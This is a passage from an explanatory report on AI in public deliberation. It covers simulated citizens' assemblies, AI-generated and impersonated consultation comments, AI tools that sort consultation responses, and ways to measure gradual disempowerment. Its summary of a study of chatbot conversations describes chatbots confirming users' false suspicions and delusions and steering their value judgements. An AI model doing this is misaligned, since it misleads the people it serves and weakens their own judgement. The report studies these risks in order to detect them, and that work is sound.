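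Developers could learn whether a model reproduces a real change in opinion only by holding the real discussion. Wali and Tayyab therefore recommend that anyone planning to simulate opinion change first run a small deliberative poll on the subject and compare the model's results with it. A general fix is unlikely to remove the need for such a poll. When Wali and Tayyab let agents see each other's responses, the number of questions about the opposing party on which GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction fell from four out of five to one. But the same change increased Gemini 2.0 Flash's exaggeration of the human shift from 6.5 times to 18 times. A council couldn't assume that a method tested on one model would work on its successor.

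Even if simulations become accurate, they can't fully replace real deliberation. Public opinion changes and new issues come up, so if governments stopped holding real assemblies, researchers would gradually lose the evidence they need to tell whether the simulated ones were still right.

### If the simulation were accurate

Suppose a future model passed every test, and the council could find out overnight that 62% of residents would support clearing a third of the forest after three days of good discussion. That would be valuable as a forecast, because officials could learn that opposition is based on a misunderstanding, or that support would fall sharply once people saw the flood estimate.

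But no resident would have learned anything. The actual residents would still hold their old views, just as a user does when their AI representative changes its position while they are away. The council could only tell opponents of the plan that they would have agreed if they had thought about it. Rountree and Gastil accept that a simulation without people can't produce the gains in knowledge, confidence and trust that real participants may get, and a more accurate model would not change that.

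Defenders of simulation can answer that a citizens' assembly leaves most people out too. If 100 residents deliberate in a town of 50,000, the other 49,900 learn nothing directly from the deliberation and never agreed to let the 100 speak for them. So leaving people out can't by itself make simulation worse than an assembly.

The remaining difference is that the 100 assembly members are residents. A neighbour who dislikes the result can ask one of them what changed her mind, and she can answer for her choice. A simulation's transcript may contain the same argument, but nobody in town was persuaded by it. Assembly members also have to live with the decision, so they have a reason to notice when an attractive plan would flood their own basements.

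Residents can also decline the invitation, complain that the organisers left out the rail yard, or walk out, as the climate sceptics did. Walking out can be a tactic, but it also shows everyone that some people don't accept the process. Agents built from residents' survey answers will debate whatever options the council gives them for as long as it likes, so the council may never find out that a resident would have walked out in protest.

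Residents could also consent by voting to let the council use a synthetic public. That would be much better than officials adopting one quietly, and it would answer part of the objection. But voters would need to understand how often the method is wrong, and approving it wouldn't mean they agreed with each result. They would also miss what they could have learned about the forest by deliberating themselves, since the simulation would teach them nothing about it.

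How much consent a simulation needs also depends on what the council claims for it. Opinion polls estimate the views of people who never answered them, and few people object, because pollsters don't claim that the public has met and decided. A council could likewise treat an accurate simulation as an estimate. But it would mislead people if it announced that "after deliberation, residents support the plan", because the residents had not deliberated.

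The council could also use a simulation more modestly, to collect arguments to bring to a public meeting. This use doesn't require accurate predictions. Jang and colleagues found that agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and most ended up giving reasons for both sides. Flechtner accepts uses like this, in which people keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason.

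The list could still mislead by leaving arguments out. Jang and colleagues had no data on the arguments real people make, so they couldn't check which ones their agents had missed. Models that produce similar arguments may all miss a local grievance, such as one over a promise the council made when it cleared the last piece of woodland. Residents should therefore be able to add to the list before anyone treats it as the agenda.

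This suggests a better option for the town that can't afford an assembly. It could print the simulated debate, invite 20 residents to the library for an evening, and ask them what the agents got wrong. Twenty volunteers wouldn't represent the town, and one evening is short. But some residents would have argued about the forest with each other, and the council would hear objections from people who could come back next month and ask what it had done about them.

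## What happens to public consultation when AI writes and reads the comments?

In a public consultation, a government lets anyone comment on a proposal before officials decide. Commenters rarely answer each other, so this is a limited form of deliberation, but it gives officials reasons from people who will have to live with the decision.

A written comment used to give officials both an argument, for example that the drain under Mill Road is too narrow to carry more rainwater, and evidence that somebody cared enough about the issue to spend an evening writing. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, worries about losing that evidence. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, he says that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort", and asks how an official can know what really matters to the public if AI reduces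 that effort to zero.

Suppose 1,000 residents mildly oppose clearing a forest and another 50 strongly oppose it. If a letter takes an evening to write, perhaps only the 50 will write one, and the council learns that about 50 people care a great deal. If software writes the letter in ten seconds, the council may receive 1,050. It then knows more about how widespread the opposition is, but it can't tell which 50 people feel strongly.

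Petitions and form letters were easy to produce long before AI, but officials could recognise the identical wording and give them less weight. AI can word every letter differently, which removes that clue. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) expects a similar change in citizens' initiatives, where AI can draft the proposed law and help organise the campaign. He predicts cheaper and more frequent votes, with less deliberation behind them.

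The argument in a comment also becomes harder to trust. Many comments are testimony, and "my cellar flooded twice last winter" is evidence only if somebody has that cellar, whereas an engineer can measure the drain under Mill Road whoever wrote the letter. If software writes 40 letters from one instruction, the council has only one observation, not the 40 it would have if 40 residents had separately noticed a problem with the drain.

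### The Southern California air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted seven to five against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones through sales targets and a fee on gas appliances. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

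Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, to generate the opposition. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

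The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed sending a comment, and three said they knew nothing about the comment sent in their name.

Those three replies are good evidence that something was wrong, but they can't show how many of the emails were false, because 97% of the people contacted never answered. People who hadn't written the emails may have been more likely than others to reply, out of alarm, or to delete the inquiry as spam.

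It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign, reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this case but confirmed that the company offers clients AI for personalising messages. He had earlier described contacting more than half a million people from its database. If about 4% of them had agreed to send a message, that would account for all the emails without AI or stolen names, but it would not explain the three denials.

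No one knows whether the emails changed the result, either. Two board members switching sides would have reversed it, and people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence. Klink said in a sponsored trade magazine article that they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he had a reason to exaggerate. The board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting had come to complain about the cost.

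The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 state and local officials urged the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in March 2026. The board had sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

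### Stolen names and borrowed words

Impersonation means sending a comment in the name of someone who hasn't agreed to it. It doesn't require AI, since people can also put stolen names on template comments, and companies have for years run "astroturf" campaigns that fake grassroots support. In the Bay Area case, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't sent the comments on air quality rules submitted in their names. According to the Sierra Club (2026), an industry association ran that campaign through Speak4, another platform that uses AI. Takemura writes that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them.

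AI drafting is different, because a real resident asks for help with her own comment. The software may influence her view, as the co-writing experiments found, but she isn't deceiving the council about who holds it.

California has written this distinction into law. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they don't write much more, or more often, than a person ordinarily would. The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in the final roll calls.

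The new prohibition covers only impersonation that uses AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the law wouldn't have applied to the emails in Los Angeles even if every name on them had been stolen, though other laws against fraud might have.

The law also lets agencies look for AI with detection tools that the big AI companies must provide. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these tools as checking images, audio and video, so they would be little help with an email. Even a perfect text detector would detect AI use rather than fraud, so it would flag an honest letter that a resident had written with a chatbot and miss a template letter written without AI and sent under a stolen name.

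### Letting AI read the comments

The UK government runs about 500 to 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team has built a tool called Consult to help officials sort them. An LLM reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials can edit. The LLM then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

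*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test so far. Consult, an AI tool, assigned themes to the answers in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials then checked every answer and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of them.

Makinson and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer thinks a letter is about flooding and rents, and Consult finds only flooding, it has found half the themes and added no wrong ones, which gives a score of 0.67 out of 1. Consult averaged 0.76, while two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored 0.81 against each other.

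The figure of 0.76 may overstate Consult's performance, because the reviewers saw its answers before giving their own. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each one, and people readily accepted AI-supplied answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But the reviewers took longer over long answers and changed more of them, so they weren't simply approving everything.

*Consult*, from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), describes an earlier test in which two policy advisers and the AI labelled the same responses by theme. A senior colleague's labels served as the correct answers. The AI matched her labels 62% of the time, and the advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, so some of the apparent error is ordinary disagreement about what a response means.

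Consult later helped with a review of the water industry that received more than 50,000 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports agreement scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and two groups of experts, and 0.74 between the two groups. This is good evidence that Consult can sort answers about as consistently as people can.

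The same press release reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is more striking but less fair, because Consult had two chances to match a group and each group had only one.

### What the summaries leave out

When AI correctly sorts a resident's answer under "flooding", the dashboard adds one to the count for that topic but doesn't record her reasons. She may have written that the drain under Mill Road is too narrow, that the developer's report measured it in a dry month, and that a wider drain would change her mind.

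Consult is also weak at identifying unexpected reasons. In the Scottish test, the label "Other" was available for answers that gave a reason outside the list of themes. Consult used it 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means an official found a reason in an answer where Consult had recorded none.

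Human reviewers were responsible for some of this. They sometimes chose "Other" by mistake, or used it for answers that were merely negative. They also concluded afterwards that Consult's first, longer list of themes had covered most of the missing reasons, and that they should have changed its themes less. So some reasons disappeared when the list was shortened, and officials took part in that editing.

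Makinson and colleagues argue that such differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they consider more important for policy than exact counts. Themes moved only about one place on average, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. On the question the evaluation uses as its example, Consult and the reviewers disagreed about which theme was most common.

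Even a perfect ranking would treat reasons as if they were votes. If 300 residents mention flooding and one engineer shows that the flood estimate used the wrong rainfall figures, her letter may be the one that should change the decision. The evaluations tested how well Consult sorts answers but don't show whether officials who use it understand the public's reasons better or worse than officials who read the letters.

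The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that its policy experts individually analysed long submissions from water companies, regulators, campaign groups and other organisations. It used Consult to help find themes in the written answers to its questionnaire, where 73% of respondents were members of the public. This was a sensible use of scarce time, since the long submissions contained a lot of extra material. But it also made organisations more likely than members of the public to have an expert follow their whole argument.

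### When no official meets a reason

Officials read every response in the Scottish test, but they may not in future. In a May 2025 press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the UK government announced that Consult would soon work on major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. Officials would still check the themes and could search the responses. DSIT acknowledged unresolved legal concerns about how to ensure that officials properly read and consider every response.

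According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is testing Consult on only a few live consultations so far and plans a wider rollout in 2027. Governments can also use AI and still read the responses themselves. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a consultation on regulating high-risk AI in which AI helped with the summary but staff still read and checked every response.

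In British planning, AI could end up both writing and reading consultation responses. A service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds for objection and ranks them by likely impact. It then writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. The housing ministry is exploring whether AI can reduce the weeks that local planners spend reading and summarising responses to their plans, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026).

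Suppose a resident asks such a service to object to the housing in the forest and sends its letter without reading it closely. The council's AI files the letter under "flood risk", and a planning officer looks at a bar chart. The consultation has produced comments, themes and a report, but no official has read the reasons in the letter, and the resident may not know what they are. AI has displaced human reasoning in both writing and reading the comment, which is a small example of what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

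Using AI to write comments and using it to read them could also reinforce each other. A campaigner who knows that software counts themes has a reason to send more letters, and a council that receives more letters needs the software more. This is a prediction from people's incentives, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

Consultations that use AI can still change policy. The Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports that, after its consultation, ministers regrouped the procedures and changed how they proposed to regulate each group, citing the responses and other discussions with interested parties. This is the kind of result that matters for the institutional test. But officials had read every response, so it is weaker evidence about a consultation in which they read only some.

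### Speeches in the House of Commons

Politicians have to give reasons in return, and some may be leaving that to AI too. In 2025 Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, accused Labour members of reading out speeches ChatGPT had written. He pointed to phrases such as "I rise to speak", according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*.

The evidence comes from an analysis of parliamentary records by the magazine Pimlico Journal. TechRound reports that the magazine tracked words in Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025 and found large increases in "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* adds that "I rise to speak" has become much more common, although MPs first used it almost 200 years ago.

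A sudden rise in several words that chatbots use often is reasonable evidence that somebody in Parliament is using one. It can't show which speeches AI wrote or how much of each. MPs may pick up the words from articles and briefings that AI helped to write, and the many members who joined after the 2024 election may rely more on stock phrases. Official records won't resolve this uncertainty. Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025) reproduces a November 2025 answer that everyone with a parliamentary account has access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat and that nobody records how they use it.

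Word counts also can't show whether an MP has thought about a speech enough to defend it. Other members can interrupt speeches in the Commons with questions, so researchers could learn more by comparing how well MPs answer when their prepared text has many of the suspicious words and when it has few. If MPs answered just as well when the text had many, the worry about lost reason-giving would be weaker.

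### Who can afford the effort?

The effort behind a letter was never a fair measure of how much its author cared. A retired lawyer can write a good objection in half an hour, while a night-shift worker who speaks little English may need a whole weekend. Her letter may still look less serious to a council that mistakes fluency for conviction. If she gives up, the council won't learn what she thinks and may conclude that people like her don't mind losing the forest.

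AI can lower that barrier. The Assembly committee says that AI already helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request government information, and that it may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Objector's founders built their service after opposing one conversion near their home. They estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning process, which few people with a demanding job and children could do.

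This case is plausible, but the committee gives no figures for who uses AI to comment or whether they would otherwise have stayed silent. AI might instead help people who already write to the council write more. A town could find out by offering a drafting assistant to a random half of its households and comparing who sent comments in each half. It should also phone some of the commenters to ask about their reasons, because a comment that its author can't explain adds little to the consultation beyond another name.

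When AI helps people take part in a consultation, it may also hide who they are. Röttger and colleagues found that readers judged writers to be better educated and richer when AI had worked on their text. This could get poor residents a fairer hearing, but it could also keep the council from realizing that complaints about rent come from people who can barely pay it.

For this reason, a rule that let officials ignore any comment containing AI text would be a mistake. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159 because they thought it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud. The committee then proposed the clause that protects people's use of AI for their own comments.

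### Possible remedies and their costs

Identity checks deal most directly with impersonation. The air district has considered setting up a secure website for comments and requiring every sender to prove they are human. But these checks can't restore comments as a sign of effort, since 20,000 real people can each press a button. Kelly Hickler, a planner, told Planning Magazine that people who fear a data leak may not comment at all, and suggested asking only for something small, such as a postcode. Residents could easily give one, but so could a firm that already has their addresses in its database.

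Checking a random sample of comments would burden fewer people. The North Carolina commissioners discovered the problem by replying. An official could ask some of the senders a short question about their letter, to check that they exist and let them add to their argument. The main weakness of this method is that few people may reply, as the air district found. Agencies could partly make up for that by requiring campaign firms to keep proof of each sender's consent.

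Officials can also separate organised campaigns from other comments without dismissing them. The Consultation Institute advises public bodies to identify coordinated AI-generated responses, handle them separately and record that they exist. The water review did something similar with openly organised campaigns, which supplied about 96% of its responses. It named each campaign, reported how many people took part, and explained where it had combined their answers with everyone else's. Separating campaigns is harder when they hide their origin, and officials could misuse the practice to play down a popular cause.

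When AI reads the comments, the best remedy is a summary that people can trace back to the originals. Beth Simone Noveck, a scholar of digital government, argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy) that AI summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and be open to challenge by the people they represent. A resident could look up her letter, see that the council had filed it under "No Reason Given", and object. But the low rate of corrections on Habermolt suggests that most people won't check, so officials would still have to read some of the comments themselves.

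Officials could start with the answers the AI couldn't place. In the Scottish test, Consult used "No Reason Given" or "Other" 1,133 times. At 23 seconds each, an official could read those answers in a little over seven hours. That would have found about a third of the answers in which reviewers saw a reason outside the list. The rest were under other themes, so officials would also need to read a random sample from every theme.

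A council can't use any of these measures to find out how many residents agree with a comment, but it can survey residents chosen at random. A survey of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the whole town's view if everyone answered, and no campaign could add people to it by writing more letters. A citizens' assembly chosen the same way could also question the engineer and the developer. Both cost money, many people decline to take part, and random selection would probably miss the one resident who has measured the drain, so the council would still need to invite comments from everyone. But it could read the comments for their arguments and use the survey to estimate how many residents agree, so a firm that sent 20,000 versions of one argument would gain nothing over a resident who sent it once.

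## How can a loss of judgement be detected early?

A council that uses AI to read the letters it receives can go back to reading them itself, but only if someone notices that the change did harm and the council still has officials who can follow an argument about, say, a drain. The longer a gradual loss of judgement goes unmeasured, the less likely either condition is to hold.

### Why a late discovery could be too late

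*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the best-known argument of this kind. *Position*, a version for a machine learning conference, argues that people could lose their influence without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or AI systems coordinating to take power. Machines would only need to become competitive alternatives to people in almost every role, including paid work, decision-making and companionship.

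The political part of the argument is that governments have a reason to take citizens' interests seriously because they need citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. As AI does more of the work, that reason weakens, and people have less power to make institutions change course. The town council, for example, relies on residents to report that a drain floods. If it can detect the flooding with sensors and predict complaints with a simulated public, it can manage without residents' letters. By the time residents object, the officials who used to answer them may have left.

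*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process inside an institution. Each time officials bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive, the institution gets worse at using it. People keep their votes and formal authority but eventually lack the expertise to contest a decision. The paper's account of the world around 2049 is speculative. Like Kulveit and colleagues' argument, it is a forecast based on incentives, not a measurement.

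*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, one critic's rough notes on the forecast, accepts that most people could lose influence but expects a small number of business owners and officials to keep theirs. The critic guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people want, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't. The distinction matters for humanity's long-term future but makes little difference to the residents, because the town has still suffered the institutional loss if the mayor and a developer keep their power and nobody else's reasons count.

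The same critic argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, when they will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. That is a fair reason not to build elaborate defences now against dangers nobody has observed. But it makes measurement more important, because people can respond to a problem only if they can detect it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out conflict, organised opposition and people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed. The emails about gas heaters in Los Angeles support his objection, since they led to newspaper investigations, calls for prosecutors to act and demands for stricter identity checks. But Jedlička stresses that people react to a situation as they interpret it. Staff at the air district became suspicious because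 some of the emails were clumsy. A loss of judgement that leaves people feeling well served might not provoke any resistance.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues made the first large-scale search for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations. They studied ordinary use on every subject, so applying their results to political deliberation requires inference.

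They looked for the three parts of situational disempowerment: false beliefs, value judgements that aren't one's own, and actions against one's values. Their example is also someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into thinking economic needs should come first, although she cares more about the trees. Or she might know the facts and what she values but, short of time, ask an AI to write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

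A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm. They give the comparison of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. This creates the potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, a resident who asks a chatbot whether it would be selfish to oppose new homes, and accepts its verdict, has relied on the chatbot's values instead of her own, though the two may agree. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained a sign of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

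The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A smaller model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the rating was mild if a chatbot let a mistaken statistic pass and severe if it confirmed someone's delusion about a government plot.

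Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Severe potential was less common for value judgements and actions, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations each. The paper found signs of actual harm involving false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%, but found none involving value judgements.

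These rates are low, but in a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for false beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot, and people who still believe a falsehood would not yet express regret.

An overall average also hides large differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm. The rate was about 5% for society and culture, which is probably the category closest to politics. It was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

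When chatbots put users at risk of forming false beliefs, they more often did so by confirming a suspicion than by inventing something, which was rarely the cause. Users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on the answer. A resident who suspects that the developer bribed the council could do the same.

The ratings are approximate. They fell within one level of a human's rating in more than 95% of test cases, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The first step also removed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. An Anthropic model was rating Anthropic's own chatbot, and other chatbots may behave differently. Outside researchers may soon be able to add to these results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*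 (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Nobody knows why the rate of troubling conversations rose. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the increase took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users talked more about risky subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have complained about them less, leaving a larger share of troubling conversations in the data. The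 rise is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that chatbots were doing more harm.

### Why satisfaction is a poor alarm

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user had apparently come to hold a false belief. The share was below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, and those signs often included regret. Approval therefore fell mainly after users had noticed the harm themselves, which is too late for an early warning.

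This doesn't prove that people like being disempowered, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows what they would have thought of a more careful answer. Some people may also have good reasons to defer to a chatbot. But the pattern fits other evidence. Writers in experiments by Röttger and colleagues often preferred AI paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than they wanted, and Shaw and Nave's participants felt more confident with an assistant that was wrong half the time.

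Asking people about their own agency has the same weakness. According to *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), how people use AI depends on how much agency they feel they gain from it. Those gains may well be real, since a chatbot can help people do things they couldn't do before. But someone losing the ability to manage without it could feel the same gains.

Companies also use people's preferences to train their models, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether this makes the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and generated 32 answers to each. They selected answers with a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting answers this way made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. This kind of training doesn't seem to push models strongly towards disempowering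 people, but companies can't rely on it to prevent disempowering replies.

Organisers should still record dissatisfaction. The participant who complained that her agent had been "steamrolled" had noticed something worth investigating. But high satisfaction isn't evidence that people are still judging for themselves.

### Lost skills that the ratings miss

Sharma and colleagues chose to measure outcomes instead of abilities. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered if she has satellite navigation.

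Their rating rules follow this principle. If a student submits an AI-written paper for a science class as her own, it doesn't count as a distortion of her actions, although it could undermine her learning. An AI-written paper for an ethics class counts as a mild distortion because the topic involves values.

Technical skills and value judgements are hard to separate in politics, because people need the skills to make the judgements. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to explain every planning report for ten years, and every explanation is accurate. Each conversation would probably be rated "none", but by the end she may be unable to read a report alone. A reader's comment in *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* raises the same worry, that good advice can subtly erode the habit of deciding for oneself. The commenter thinks such cases might be the majority, though there is no data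 to test this.

A separate rating for reliance comes closer to measuring lost ability, because it records signs that someone struggles to function without AI. But it depends on what users reveal in a conversation, and people who are out of practice may not know it. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person's decline over hundreds of them. A chat transcript also can't show whether the council read the resulting letter.

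### Comparing six indicators

People can lose ownership, ability or influence while keeping the other two, so no single measure would give adequate warning. Six indicators together could cover all three.

| Indicator | What it could detect | How early | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rates | People no longer check what AI writes for them | Within weeks, from ordinary records | A more accurate AI also needs fewer corrections |
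| Ability to explain one's position | An opinion or letter isn't really the person's own | Within days of her forming it | Fluent people can defend borrowed views, and many people struggle without having used AI |
| Diversity of opinions | People are converging on an AI's default answer | Possibly before anyone loses a skill | People may truly agree, or AI may have changed only their wording |
| Unaided tests | People try less or reason worse without AI | Effort may drop within minutes, but a lasting loss takes months to confirm | Tiredness, missed practice or an unfamiliar setting |
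| Deliberative Reason Index before and after discussion | Discussion no longer makes a group's reasoning more consistent | After several forums | Very similar participants score well from the start, and scores can rise when dissenters leave |
| Tracing decisions to people's reasons | The institution no longer depends on those reasons | As soon as its procedures change | Officials or an AI can attach reasons to a decision afterwards |

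People probably stop checking before they lose the ability to check, so correction rates could give the earliest warning. But a low rate is ambiguous, as Habermolt's was. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of its drafts and users correct half of those mistakes, for a correction rate of 5%. If a new model makes a mistake in only 2% of drafts, the correction rate will fall to 1% even if users are just as careful.

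Planted mistakes would solve this problem, because the share of them that users catch doesn't depend on how many mistakes the AI makes by itself. With users' consent, a platform could occasionally reverse a position in a draft, see whether the user notices, and reveal the change before anyone else reads it. The share caught would probably overstate how well users normally check drafts, though, because people who know about the test will read more carefully.

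Similar-sounding letters about the forest don't show that residents' reasons have become less diverse, because an AI may have tidied up the prose without affecting the reasons. To measure the diversity of reasons, researchers could ask a random sample of residents to write down their main reasons before opening a chatbot, then count the distinct reasons in the notes and in the finished letters. If the notes contain 25 reasons and the letters only nine, the debate has narrowed. The researchers would also need to ask residents why they dropped reasons, since the chatbot may have shown them that some were weak.

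Unaided tests measure individual ability most directly, but they need careful timing. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, after using AI for about 15 minutes, people did worse without it, so a low score on the same day may reflect only a temporary drop. A town would also have to test abilities those experiments left out, such as weighing values and listening to an opponent.

The Deliberative Reason Index measures some of this, but it gives one score for a whole group, so a forum of 50 people yields only one change in score. It could also mislead researchers about when the harm occurred. If everyone asks the same chatbot about the forest before the meeting, the group's score may start high and rise only slightly during the discussion. The discussion would then appear to have failed, although the lack of diversity arose before it began.

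Tracing decisions to people's reasons is the only indicator of the six that tests the institution directly. Changing the reasons and seeing whether the advice changes is a better test than checking a paper trail, because an AI can link every paragraph of a decision to some resident's letter after the councillors have made up their minds. Two planning officers could work independently from copies of the same file, one with the engineer's letter about the wrong rainfall figures and one without it. Officers differ anyway, so the test would need many such pairs. If strong letters made no difference across them, residents' reasons would not be influencing the advice. The councillors would see the complete file before the real vote.

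If each of the six indicators has an independent 5% chance of signalling a loss that hasn't happened, a town that uses them all has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The town should therefore decide in advance which indicator matters most for each kind of loss and how large a drop would count. It could treat any other alarm as a reason to measure again.

### A trial large enough to find a small loss

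Indicators can show that something has changed, but a randomised trial is needed to show that AI caused the change. The trial could run in citizens' assemblies, among people who have all agreed to attend. A lottery would give some tables an AI assistant to use while they discussed local issues over several months, and the other tables would get the same time and information from human staff.

Participants would take an unaided test before the assembly, the day after its last session and six months later. Each test would use a new local issue. They would compare two conflicting estimates, give the best reason for a view they reject and answer an objection in conversation. Assessors who didn't know which participants had used AI would combine the results of the three tasks into one score.

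A study needs more people to detect a smaller loss. Researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores are spread. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 42nd percentile. Nobody would notice this in one person, but it could matter across a whole country, especially if it grew over time.

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

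n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With d at 0.2, the formula gives 392, so the trial needs about 390 people in each group.

A typical assembly is much smaller. If organisers split 100 people into two groups of 50, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 × √(2/50), or 0.56 standard deviations. That is larger than most effects found in related experiments. Li and colleagues' chatbot improved discussion quality by about 0.3. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a whole conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 0.36.

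If the true loss were 0.2, this single assembly would have only about a 17% chance of detecting it. A town that found no significant difference could wrongly conclude that its AI assistant was safe. An assembly that did detect the loss would overstate it, because the measured loss would have to be at least 0.39, about twice the true loss, to be statistically significant.

These numbers are still too optimistic, because people at the same table influence each other. A good facilitator or a domineering member can affect everyone's score, so ten people at a table provide less information than ten people who never met. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people at each table and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tables.

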